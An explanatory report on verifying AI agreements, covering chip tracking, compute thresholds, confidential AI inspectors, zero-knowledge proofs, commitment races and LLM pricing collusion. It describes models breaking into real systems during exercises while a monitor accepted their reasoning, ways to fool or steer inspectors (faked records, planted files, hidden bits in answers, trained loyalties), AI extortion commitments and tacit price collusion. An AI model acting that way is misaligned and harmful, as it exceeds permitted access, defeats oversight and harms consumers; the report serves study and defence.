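- **Where the chips are.** A chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, if nobody can steal its signing key. Alternatively, inspectors can count the chips, match their serial numbers to a register and install cameras.
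- **What the chips are doing.** A secure processor could classify the work automatically. Inspectors can instead read the code.
- **Whether the work has changed.** Inspectors can read the code once while recording the power and network use of approved work. Afterwards they watch only those readings, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes.
- **Whether chips are idle.** Inspectors can confirm that a data centre draws no power.

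According to 2024 estimates, registers and physical inspections would take less than a year to set up, while chips that report their own location would take two to four years.

Inspectors could also prevent large training runs without reading any code, by limiting the connections between groups of chips. If each group of 128 chips had an outside link that carried one megabyte a second, it could still serve 1,000 users at 50 words or word-pieces a second, which takes about 0.2 megabytes a second. But training one model across many groups requires sharing updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion weights, an update of one byte per weight would take more than eleven days to send, and training takes many thousands of updates. Cameras and occasional visits could confirm that nobody had added a faster cable.

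Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if states need verification soon. But it would hinder permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video, and it might fail if developers learn to train with much less communication between chips.

Arms control offers precedents for such access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. It also notes significant limits to the comparison with AI. For example, a lost chip looks much like any other computer part from a distance.

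The other limit is how much an AI inspector might learn. Anyone who reads a laboratory's code could take away the methods behind its lead. METR, which evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended on it.

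That arrangement works between an evaluator and a company that invited it, but a rival government would want the evidence itself. Still, companies are getting used to outsiders. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and let them monitor figures such as how it divides its computing power.

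### Following the chips

All these methods start from chips that the checker knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements and asked what would fail first if a violation needed less and less computing. Monitoring known chips would get more expensive but would still work, since in the worst case inspectors could shut a building down. Tracking new chips would also still work, because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and only three companies make the special memory they need.

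Rivals cannot reliably find chips that are already hidden. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Epoch was looking for large sites, and a government with inspectors and spies would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller data centres are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

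Ten thousand chips are one in 2,000 of those Epoch AI counted. On the earlier assumptions, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. An agreement would therefore need a nearly complete count of existing chips when it began, and good tracking afterward. Watching only the leading AI companies would fall far short. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that together they probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power.

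Attempts to keep advanced American chips out of China show how hard tracking is without such a system.

- In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with smuggling at least $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. According to Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, they allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector.
- In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 advanced Nvidia servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that they described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. As Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, notes, this happened even though the United States had relaxed its restrictions.
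- In the autumn, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

These are allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found. At $30,000 each, Baker and colleagues' price for an H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, because a server contains more than AI chips, but even 20,000 would be twice what a 10-megawatt site holds.

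EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes the usual methods as companies that look legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. The alleged fake servers also show that an inspector who only counts boxes can be fooled. Attestation would make this much harder, as long as the chips' signing keys were secure.

A smuggler can also rent out chips without moving them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. A register of where each chip is and who owns it does not show who is using it from abroad. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would restrict access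 to cloud computing for states outside the agreement. Monitoring what the chips do can close this gap, but only in countries that let the monitors in.

### When training needs less computing

Every method that counts chips or operations assumes that dangerous models need a lot of them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (December 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher.

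A limit of 10^26 FLOPs would have missed those models. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face hacking incident outside regulation. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

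A tenfold lower limit would leave a cheat with less to hide. Ten thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month. A site with 1,000 H100s would draw around one megawatt and need ten months.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new training methods on the assumption that monitors watched every group of chips large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects were easier than the proposal had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

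In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods make each operation about three times as effective, so matching that model would now take about 10^26. If methods improved threefold every year, the number needed would fall to 10^25 in just over two years.

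Lowering the limit to keep up would bring more developers under inspection. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. An international agency could probably inspect a few hundred declared models, but it would have much more trouble finding undeclared ones.

A single computing total also hides differences between kinds of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 model took less than 10 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-4o to predict text, yet brought far larger gains per operation. A developer just below a limit could therefore gain a lot from a small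 violation.

Rivals could limit what models can do instead of how much computing is used to train them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned of drawbacks, including that pretraining loss does not measure the abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning.

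A rival could check a model's reported loss by testing the model on a trusted computer, but could not tell from the test whether the developer had a better model elsewhere. To rule that out, the rival would again need to know what all the developer's chips had been doing, so limits on ability can supplement chip monitoring but cannot replace it.

Rivals could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines this option. An experiment can be much smaller than a full training run, and so easier to hide. The paper also acknowledges that work on verification could guide evaders.

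Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Rules on chip production, and perhaps on the most expensive experiments, could give governments more time, but with serious drawbacks.

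This goal suits rivals who want to slow a race with each other better than it suits a world that wants to ban an ability outright. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need nearly twelve years to train it, but could catch up with last year's models much sooner. Two leading states could therefore limit each other's largest runs with some confidence long after they could no longer stop others from reaching the level they had already passed.

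## Could an AI inspector check secrets without revealing them?

An inspector who reads a laboratory's code could take away its methods, so a leading developer has reason to refuse an inspection or to allow one too shallow to show whether it is complying. Nuclear inspectors could sometimes avoid this problem. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked a factory in Utah. Neither side had to see the other's designs. But a forbidden training run may differ from a permitted one only in its code and data, the things a rival would most like to have. An analysis in War on the Rocks therefore treats what an observation reveals beyond what it is meant to check as a basic question for any AI agreement.

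An AI inspector could in principle read everything without keeping any secrets, because the parties can erase it once it has answered their questions, whereas a human inspector can't unlearn a training method.

### How an inspection would run

Forethought calls this confidential monitoring. In its sketch, organisation A wants to prove something about its work to organisation B.

1. A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer.
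2. The auditor reads A's data where B cannot see it, and asks A for anything that seems important but missing.
3. The auditor reports its answers, along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions.
4. Both sides receive the report, and the operator deletes A's data.

In the simplest version, both sides trust whoever runs the AI auditor. A more ambitious version would give them reasons to trust the hardware instead, including evidence that it runs the agreed software and cannot keep or leak what it reads. Attestation could supply part of that evidence.

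The idea is part of a wider approach that Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, calls structured transparency. The parties control which information flows to whom, so they don't have to choose between secrecy and full disclosure. The tools include redaction, limits on how often someone may ask, filters on what they may ask, and AI systems that search for specific threats. States could use them to give limited assurances about their weapons without opening their files.

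*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes what the sealed environment would need. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. The model must keep no memory between uses, and information may leave only through the agreed channel. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' private data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database, and can output only YES or NO.

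They also describe an extreme version in which engineers would build an open model directly into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, and put it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The chip would lose its memory when the power went off, and it could output only the numbers 1 to 10. No such device exists, but the design shows that much of the problem is ordinary engineering, and that the rest is whether the model judges well and honestly.

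### Proofs that need no inspector

Cryptographers have a method that avoids trusting a judge. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A classic example uses points joined by lines. A claims to have coloured the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and wants to convince B without showing the colouring. In each round, A shuffles the three colours at random and covers every point. B picks one line, and A uncovers its two ends. If A is honest, B sees two different colours in random order, which tells B nothing about the rest. If A has no valid colouring, at least one line would expose this. With 20 lines, B picks such a line at least 5 per cent of the time, so a cheat survives 100 rounds with a probability of at most

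0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 per cent.

In practice, cryptography replaces the covers, so that A cannot change a colour after B has chosen a line.

Zero-knowledge proofs need an exactly stated claim. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a way to prove that a system obeys a formal specification without disclosing how the system works, but the work of producing the proof grows with the square of the number of states the system can be in. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), open-ended claims such as "this code has no unsafe dependencies" are hard to encode for these proofs, whereas a language model in a sealed machine could read the code and judge whether the claim holds.

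Some claims also depend on an outside judgement or measurement. Suppose a drug company wants to convince a partner that a secret molecule passed a laboratory test. The partner would have to see the molecule to order the test itself, but if it relies on the company's account, the company can invent the result. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that no zero-knowledge method works for every claim of this kind, even if checking is allowed to take much longer than the original computation.

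They also found a way around the problem. If the laboratory signs each result, the company can prove that it holds a validly signed result without showing it. The partner then has to trust the laboratory, which still sees the molecule. An AI inspector in a sealed machine could take the laboratory's place, signing its judgement on the open-ended question while a zero-knowledge proof covers the questions with exact answers.

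| | Zero-knowledge proof | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable claims | Exact ones, such as "the logged operations add up to less than 10^26" | Open-ended ones, such as "nothing in this code tries to evade the monitors" |
| What the parties must trust | Mathematical assumptions | The model and the machine it runs on |
| Chance of a false result | Tiny and calculable | Known only from testing |
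| What leaks | Nothing beyond the truth of the claim | Whatever the answers can carry |

Neither method shows that the hidden data are genuine. A company can prove a true statement about the contents of a false log, a weakness that *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) calls the source-integrity gap.

A language model is also a poor substitute for a proof where a proof would work. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check colourings of 1,000 random graphs. It was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised only 14 per cent of the valid colourings. The researchers also found that models wrote a correct program for checking a colouring more often than they checked it correctly themselves, which probably still holds even though Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old. A good AI inspector would therefore write a program where it could, and use its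 own judgement only for questions that no program can settle.

### Two secrets in one machine

The most advanced real trial so far was between partners. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from a private safety benchmark. Google wanted to keep the model's weights private, and the benchmark's owners wanted to keep the questions from Google because a developer that has seen a test can train for it. An earlier pilot had used only the small, public model GPT-2 and five sample questions.

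Both sides checked a signed fingerprint of a protected machine's software, then sent the machine their encrypted secrets. The machine would run only code that both had approved. Either side could hide parts of its code if those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out.

The trial fell short of this design in ways that would matter to a rival. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the engineers could not replace in time, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. The test ran on Google's own cloud, and Google's services checked the signature. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), one of the evaluators, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, as a partner reasonably might. Human staff at AVERI judged the model's answers, so the pilot tested the sealed room without an AI inspector inside it.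 Trask and colleagues give no error rates. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, rather than computing power.

### Leaks through the answers

A sealed machine can still leak secrets through its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype to measure how much leaks. Small language models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, ran inside a protected machine and answered questions about documents containing private names, places, dates and contact details. Attackers used automatically generated prompts to try to extract these details.

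Without further protection, the models revealed secrets in 49 to 100 per cent of their answers to hostile questions. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist, and added another model that checked each answer and rewrote any that disclosed a secret. Leakage fell to between 0 and 5 per cent across all their tests. If 2 per cent of hostile questions succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 35 has a better than even chance of getting at least one secret. The true leakage rate is probably higher, because the researchers counted only secrets that an automatic detector had recognised in advance.

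The protected models' answers scored between 0.62 and 0.80, where 1 means a perfect match with the reference answers. The unprotected models had similar scores in most tests, so most of the shortfall comes from using small models and from a measure that penalises different wording. In earlier benchmarks, the sealed hardware slowed models by less than 7 per cent. By comparison, one cryptographic system that hides the data from the computers processing it takes about five minutes to produce one word or word-piece.

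Duddu and He's attackers could ask anything. An inspector that answers only a fixed list of questions would be much harder to attack, but a party could still use those questions to extract a secret. Suppose B may choose any number and ask whether A's largest training run used more operations than that. If B knows only that the run used between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, B can find the number to within 1 per cent by asking ten questions, each halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. The parties should therefore fix the thresholds before the inspection and limit how often either can ask.

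The report on access creates another channel through which secrets could leak. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If the inspector also gives its confidence as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, each answer can carry up to 7.7 bits. A hundred answers could then hide about 96 characters of text, enough for a short description of a training trick. Replacing the percentage with three grades would cut this by about two thirds, but the parties would learn less about how far to trust each answer, so they have to decide which risk is worse.

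### Whose inspector is it?

Hidden messages are a risk only if the inspector, or someone who shaped it, is trying to send them. An inspector loyal to its maker might also wrongly clear that maker of every violation. Attestation would not reveal such a loyalty if someone had trained it into the agreed weights. Shumailov and colleagues assume that experts have checked the model for backdoors of this kind, which nobody can yet do with much confidence.

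Both sides can study a public model, but A could also run a copy for months, searching for files that make the model overlook a violation, and then plant those files in its own data. Keeping the model secret prevents this, but then the parties cannot examine it for hidden loyalties.

One remedy is for each side to choose an inspector and for any disagreement between the two to be investigated. Loyalty to A could then hide a violation only if both inspectors shared it. B's inspector might still accuse A falsely or try to send B secrets, so the permitted outputs would have to be very narrow. A co-author's comment beneath Forethought's sketches suggests a cheaper variant: running older models alongside the newest and looking into discrepancies. Older models are less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, though they are also easier to fool.

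### Faked surroundings

Even a loyal inspector depends on what A shows it. A could supply edited logs or a copy of its systems with the forbidden project removed. If A published a fingerprint of its records every day, the inspector could later check that the records matched, so A could not alter them without detection after learning the questions. But A could still have written false records from the start.

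A reader of Forethought's sketches asked how monitoring could work when AI makes plausible false evidence easy to produce. The author replied that this was the main reason to consider confidential monitoring the hardest of the proposed technologies. An inspector would have to explore actively, perhaps with internet access and robots carrying cameras, instead of relying on the evidence it was given. Everything it saw might still be fake, but the author thinks it is vastly harder to build a fake environment that stays consistent while an inspector probes it.

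Evidence from 2026 shows that probing is not enough. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Claude Mythos 5 saw many signs that its surroundings were real, yet only 1 per cent of its actions were followed by reasoning that clearly labelled the evidence as real. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems.

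Another model, an internal research system, tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. When Anthropic replayed that stage many times, the model reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of runs. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, applied afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

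These models mistook a real environment for a fake one, while the danger for an inspector is mistaking a fake one for real. Anthropic also doubts that Mythos 5 was entirely sincere, because edits that made the environment look more real barely changed its behaviour. So the incidents don't measure how often an inspector would mistake a forgery for the real thing. They do show capable models keeping their initial account of their surroundings when dropping it would have meant abandoning the task. An inspector with a report to finish is in a similar position if it starts by assuming that it is examining the company's main data centre.

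Some remedies follow from the same results. Fresh copies could judge pieces of evidence separately, without knowing the first inspector's conclusions, although they would miss a forgery that shows only when two records conflict. The parties could also split a long inspection into short ones, so that the inspector's instructions stay recent. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40 per cent if it came three moves earlier. Training also helps, since Anthropic's newer models showed less of this biased reasoning.

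An inspector also has to notice when it hasn't seen all the relevant records. Anthropic's first AI-run search for incidents missed a set of relevant transcripts and therefore missed the fourth incident, even though Anthropic was searching its own records and nobody was hiding anything.

### When the facts are agreed and the verdict is not

The reader who asked about false evidence accepted that physical checks would help, but replied that cameras can't verify most commitments, because whether actions count as compliance or evasion depends on how people interpret language. The reader feared that an AI monitor would lend authority to one interpretation while appearing to report the truth. The author answered that a capable system can infer a lot from what cameras show, and that the main aim was to widen the range of possible agreements, not to settle the cases hardest to observe.

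Both points are sound, and they apply to different agreements. A limit on the number of chips in a building leaves little to interpret. But suppose two states ban training "intended to improve" an AI system's ability to hack. A developer trains a model on ordinary programming tasks, and it becomes a better hacker. Even if an inspector established every fact about that training, the two states could still disagree about whether it broke the ban. Secrecy makes the dispute worse, because the state receiving the inspector's verdict doesn't get the evidence it would need to challenge it.

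The parties could reduce such disputes by testing the inspector on several hundred invented cases before either knew which ones would matter to it. Their disagreements over these cases would reveal gaps in the agreement while the gaps were still easy to fix. The inspector should also be able to answer "unclear", since a forced YES or NO would hide the hardest judgements. An arbitrator could then decide the unclear cases, but would have to see the secrets too.

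### Where an inspector could start

Forethought suggests starting with audits that involve commercial secrets. A company could show investors that it is financially sound without disclosing its accounts, or show that its suppliers treat workers properly without naming the suppliers. In a lawsuit, an inspector could check that one side had withheld only documents it was legally allowed to withhold. Mistakes in these cases cost money, and a court can order fuller disclosure if someone suspects fraud. Private safety tests like Google's belong in the same group, as long as the developer and the tester both want an accurate result.

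Government watchdogs could use a similar system soon. Forethought proposes that AI compare an agency's internal records with its public statements and flag discrepancies. People with a legal right to see the records would then check the serious discrepancies, so the AI would not have to be infallible.

Rival states lack that backstop. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. If an inspector read that many and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise about 48,000 false alarms, and the other side's officials could not read the transcripts to check which alarms were real. Limiting false alarms to ten would require an error rate of about one in 48 million. Screening in several stages would help, but each stage would have to run inside the sealed machine, on a model that both sides trusted.

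A data centre that both sides trust may be available before an AI inspector that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, proposes a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations on private data. It concludes that checking AI work in data centres this way appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could verify complex properties without disclosing anything else, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

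Until then, an inspector's report of a violation will be more useful to rivals than a report of compliance. The inspector can identify the building or training run where it found a violation, and the agreement can require A to let human inspectors examine only that. A report of compliance gives B nothing specific to check, and an inspector that A had deceived would send the same report.

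## What harm could cheap coordination and commitment do?

Tools that make promises easier to believe do the same for threats, and tools that help rivals reach a safety agreement can also help them fix prices. The harm can therefore come from binding commitments themselves, or from coordination that everyone else would rather prevent.

### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

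| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If B is certain that A will dare, B does best to swerve, because swerving gives B 1 and crashing gives B −9. A can make B certain by throwing its steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. B could do the same to A, so each has a reason to act first, and if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

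The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*. The essay considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to any threat they believe.

The drivers hurry because locking in is better only when the other driver is unlikely to have done so already. Suppose each driver can secretly lock in "dare" before the game. A driver who hasn't locked in finds out whether the other has, and swerves if so. If neither has, they play the ordinary game, where the symmetric equilibrium is for each to dare one time in six, with an average payoff of about 2.67 each. If q is the chance that B has locked in, A gets 5 − 14q on average by locking in and 2.67 − 1.67q by waiting, so locking in is better whenever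 q is below about 19 per cent.

In equilibrium, each driver therefore locks in about 19 per cent of the time. The power to commit raises the chance of a crash from 2.8 to 5.4 per cent and lowers each driver's average payoff from 2.67 to 2.35.

Kokotajlo adds that committing "first" means committing before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. A party that learns of the other's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, so an AI system that studies its rival carefully before deciding may only find out what it has to give up. Such systems would collectively gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner.

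Even a commitment to resist bullying can cause a fight. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems, A and B, that each resolve to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. Suppose they must divide 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains and gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to about 117. Each then sees the other's demand as unfair and is bound to punish it.

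One objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people cannot easily make themselves keep a terrible vow, whereas an AI system could do so by altering its own code. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against, so concern for reputation, which restrains human bullies, would restrain them less. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. It would be smaller for AI systems that resent threats as people do, although they could still fight over what counts as a threat.

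The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by its rival if it committed itself before predicting what the rival would do. Its author soon announced a potentially fatal flaw, and now thinks the scheme might only prevent a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. That would still help in the example above, where the demands overlap by 17.

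### Extortion

Suppose A can do 50 of damage to B but would lose 5 itself by doing so, and demands 20 to leave B alone. If A cannot commit to attacking, B can safely refuse, because A would lose 5 and gain nothing by attacking. But if A hands the decision to a program that attacks unless the payment arrives, B must choose between losing 20 and losing 50. B pays, so the program doesn't attack and A gains 20 without losing the 5.

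B would be safe if it had already bound itself never to pay, and A knew it. Often A won't know. If a share r of victims refuse, a threat brings A an average of

20(1 − r) − 5r = 20 − 25r,

so threats are profitable until more than 80 per cent of victims refuse. If automation cuts the cost of an attack to 1, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. Refusing to pay protects people only if nearly everyone does it.

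*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes, following the economist Thomas Schelling, that credible commitments stabilise good agreements but also make threats more efficient. An extortionist may need only a simple automatic trigger, which works without the victim's cooperation.

### Commitments that depend on the other side

Conditional commitments are the obvious remedy. In Chicken, each driver could submit a program that checks whether the other driver's program is identical. If it is, a shared coin flip decides who dares; otherwise, the program dares. If both drivers submit this program, each gets 3 on average, and a driver who submits anything else against it gets at most 1.

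This works once the drivers have agreed on the text. Before that, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, each may expect to win the ordinary game and get 5, and then neither sees an average of 3 as an improvement. Each also has a reason to claim this confidence without having it. If they submit different texts, and each text makes its driver dare when the two don't match, the drivers crash.

A compulsory delay before commitments become binding could help, because each side would have time to see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. The two would then compete over who withdraws, but at least each would know what the other had committed to.

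Other fights start because one side underestimates the other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where revealing the truth doesn't help. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and fighting costs each side 10. B wins 70 per cent of the time if its army is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak, and only B knows which it is. B therefore expects 60 from a war if it is strong and 20 if it is weak.

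A can make B only one offer. An offer of 60 always avoids war and leaves A with 40. An offer of 20 leaves A with 80 if B is weak but leads to a war worth 20 to A if B is strong. The low offer is better for A on average unless the chance that B is strong exceeds two thirds, so A takes the risk and sometimes gets a war.

A strong B could invite inspectors, but they would also discover the weak point in its defences. A would then offer 60, which is no more than B expects from fighting, and could also attack the weak point. So B keeps its strength secret, and the two sides fight.

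DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals B's secrets only to a program bound to use them as agreed. To learn them, A's program would have to commit to leaving the weak point alone and to giving B between 60 and 80, a range in which both do better than by fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain fully efficient outcomes, including in bargaining problems where Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that private information makes those outcomes impossible without verified disclosure.

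The proof assumes that a party can withhold information but cannot fake it, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say the necessary abilities are beyond current systems. Their devices could prevent a war caused by a lack of information, but the two sides would still have to choose a figure between 60 and 80, and could race to commit first.

### Making the clash harmless

Rivals who cannot agree on who should yield may still be able to agree to make their clash less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament lets a commission decide whether to send an army to claim it.

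| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do. But they can jointly instruct them to claim the desert only by sending an unarmed leader, and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should play it the same way. If both claim the desert, however, no war follows, and each country really gets 1 instead of −3.

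Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change of instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that they should accept the change.

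The argument relies on the assumptions that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, that removing such options wouldn't change how they play, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament's instruction must also depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5 to an armed claimant.

The scheme depends on the commissions still fearing a clash that has become harmless. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes "renegotiation", which raises the same issue. If both sides use renegotiation programs, the programs replace a failed outcome with one that is better for everybody. But this guarantee can fail if people change their strategies in response to it. Suppose two drivers in Chicken had programs that turned any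 crash into a settlement worth 1 to each. They would gain if they drove as before. But daring would now never be worse than swerving, so both would dare every time and get 1 each, less than the 2.67 they averaged when they could crash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that side payments make safe improvements possible in many more games. Side payments don't help in the Chicken game above, though, because every outcome except the crash already gives the drivers a total of 6. The researchers therefore bring in an outside bettor. The drivers play on paper and carry out a harmless outcome worth 6 in total, whatever the result on paper. If both dared on paper, which in the real game would have lost them 18 in total, they pay the bettor the difference of 24. Each driver is then as badly off as in a crash, but the bettor receives the 24 that a real crash would have destroyed. With a 1 in 36 chance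 of a crash, the bet is worth 0.67, and if the bettor pays that in advance, the drivers' combined average rises from 5.33 to 6.

Bettors might accept that arrangement for a commercial dispute. For a war, the loser of the paper game would have to hand over an enormous sum while it could still fight, so the scheme needs a commitment device strong enough to make the loser pay. The same game may also have several safe improvements, and the parties must then bargain over which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in randomly generated games that allowing payments tends to make that bargaining harder.

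### Sellers that never speak to each other

The best evidence about harmful coordination comes from pricing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) surveys research that includes a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

Earlier learning algorithms could reach high prices in simulations, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), this led Fish and colleagues to ask whether modern AI systems without these limitations would also reach high prices on their own. They found that models told only to maximise long-run profit quickly reached prices above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate.

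In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how robust collusion is among agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with much less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
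| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

On these figures, a crowded market with varied sellers is fairly safe. Lee's results are less reassuring. Four sellers, each run by an inexpensive model, set prices for 200 periods in markets where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price, which maximised their joint profit, was 2.05. When all four ran on Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, against 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Sellers running on GPT captured none, but their customers did not benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level.

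Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that followed its lead, so an authority that punished only the firm raising prices would miss the firms that profited most.

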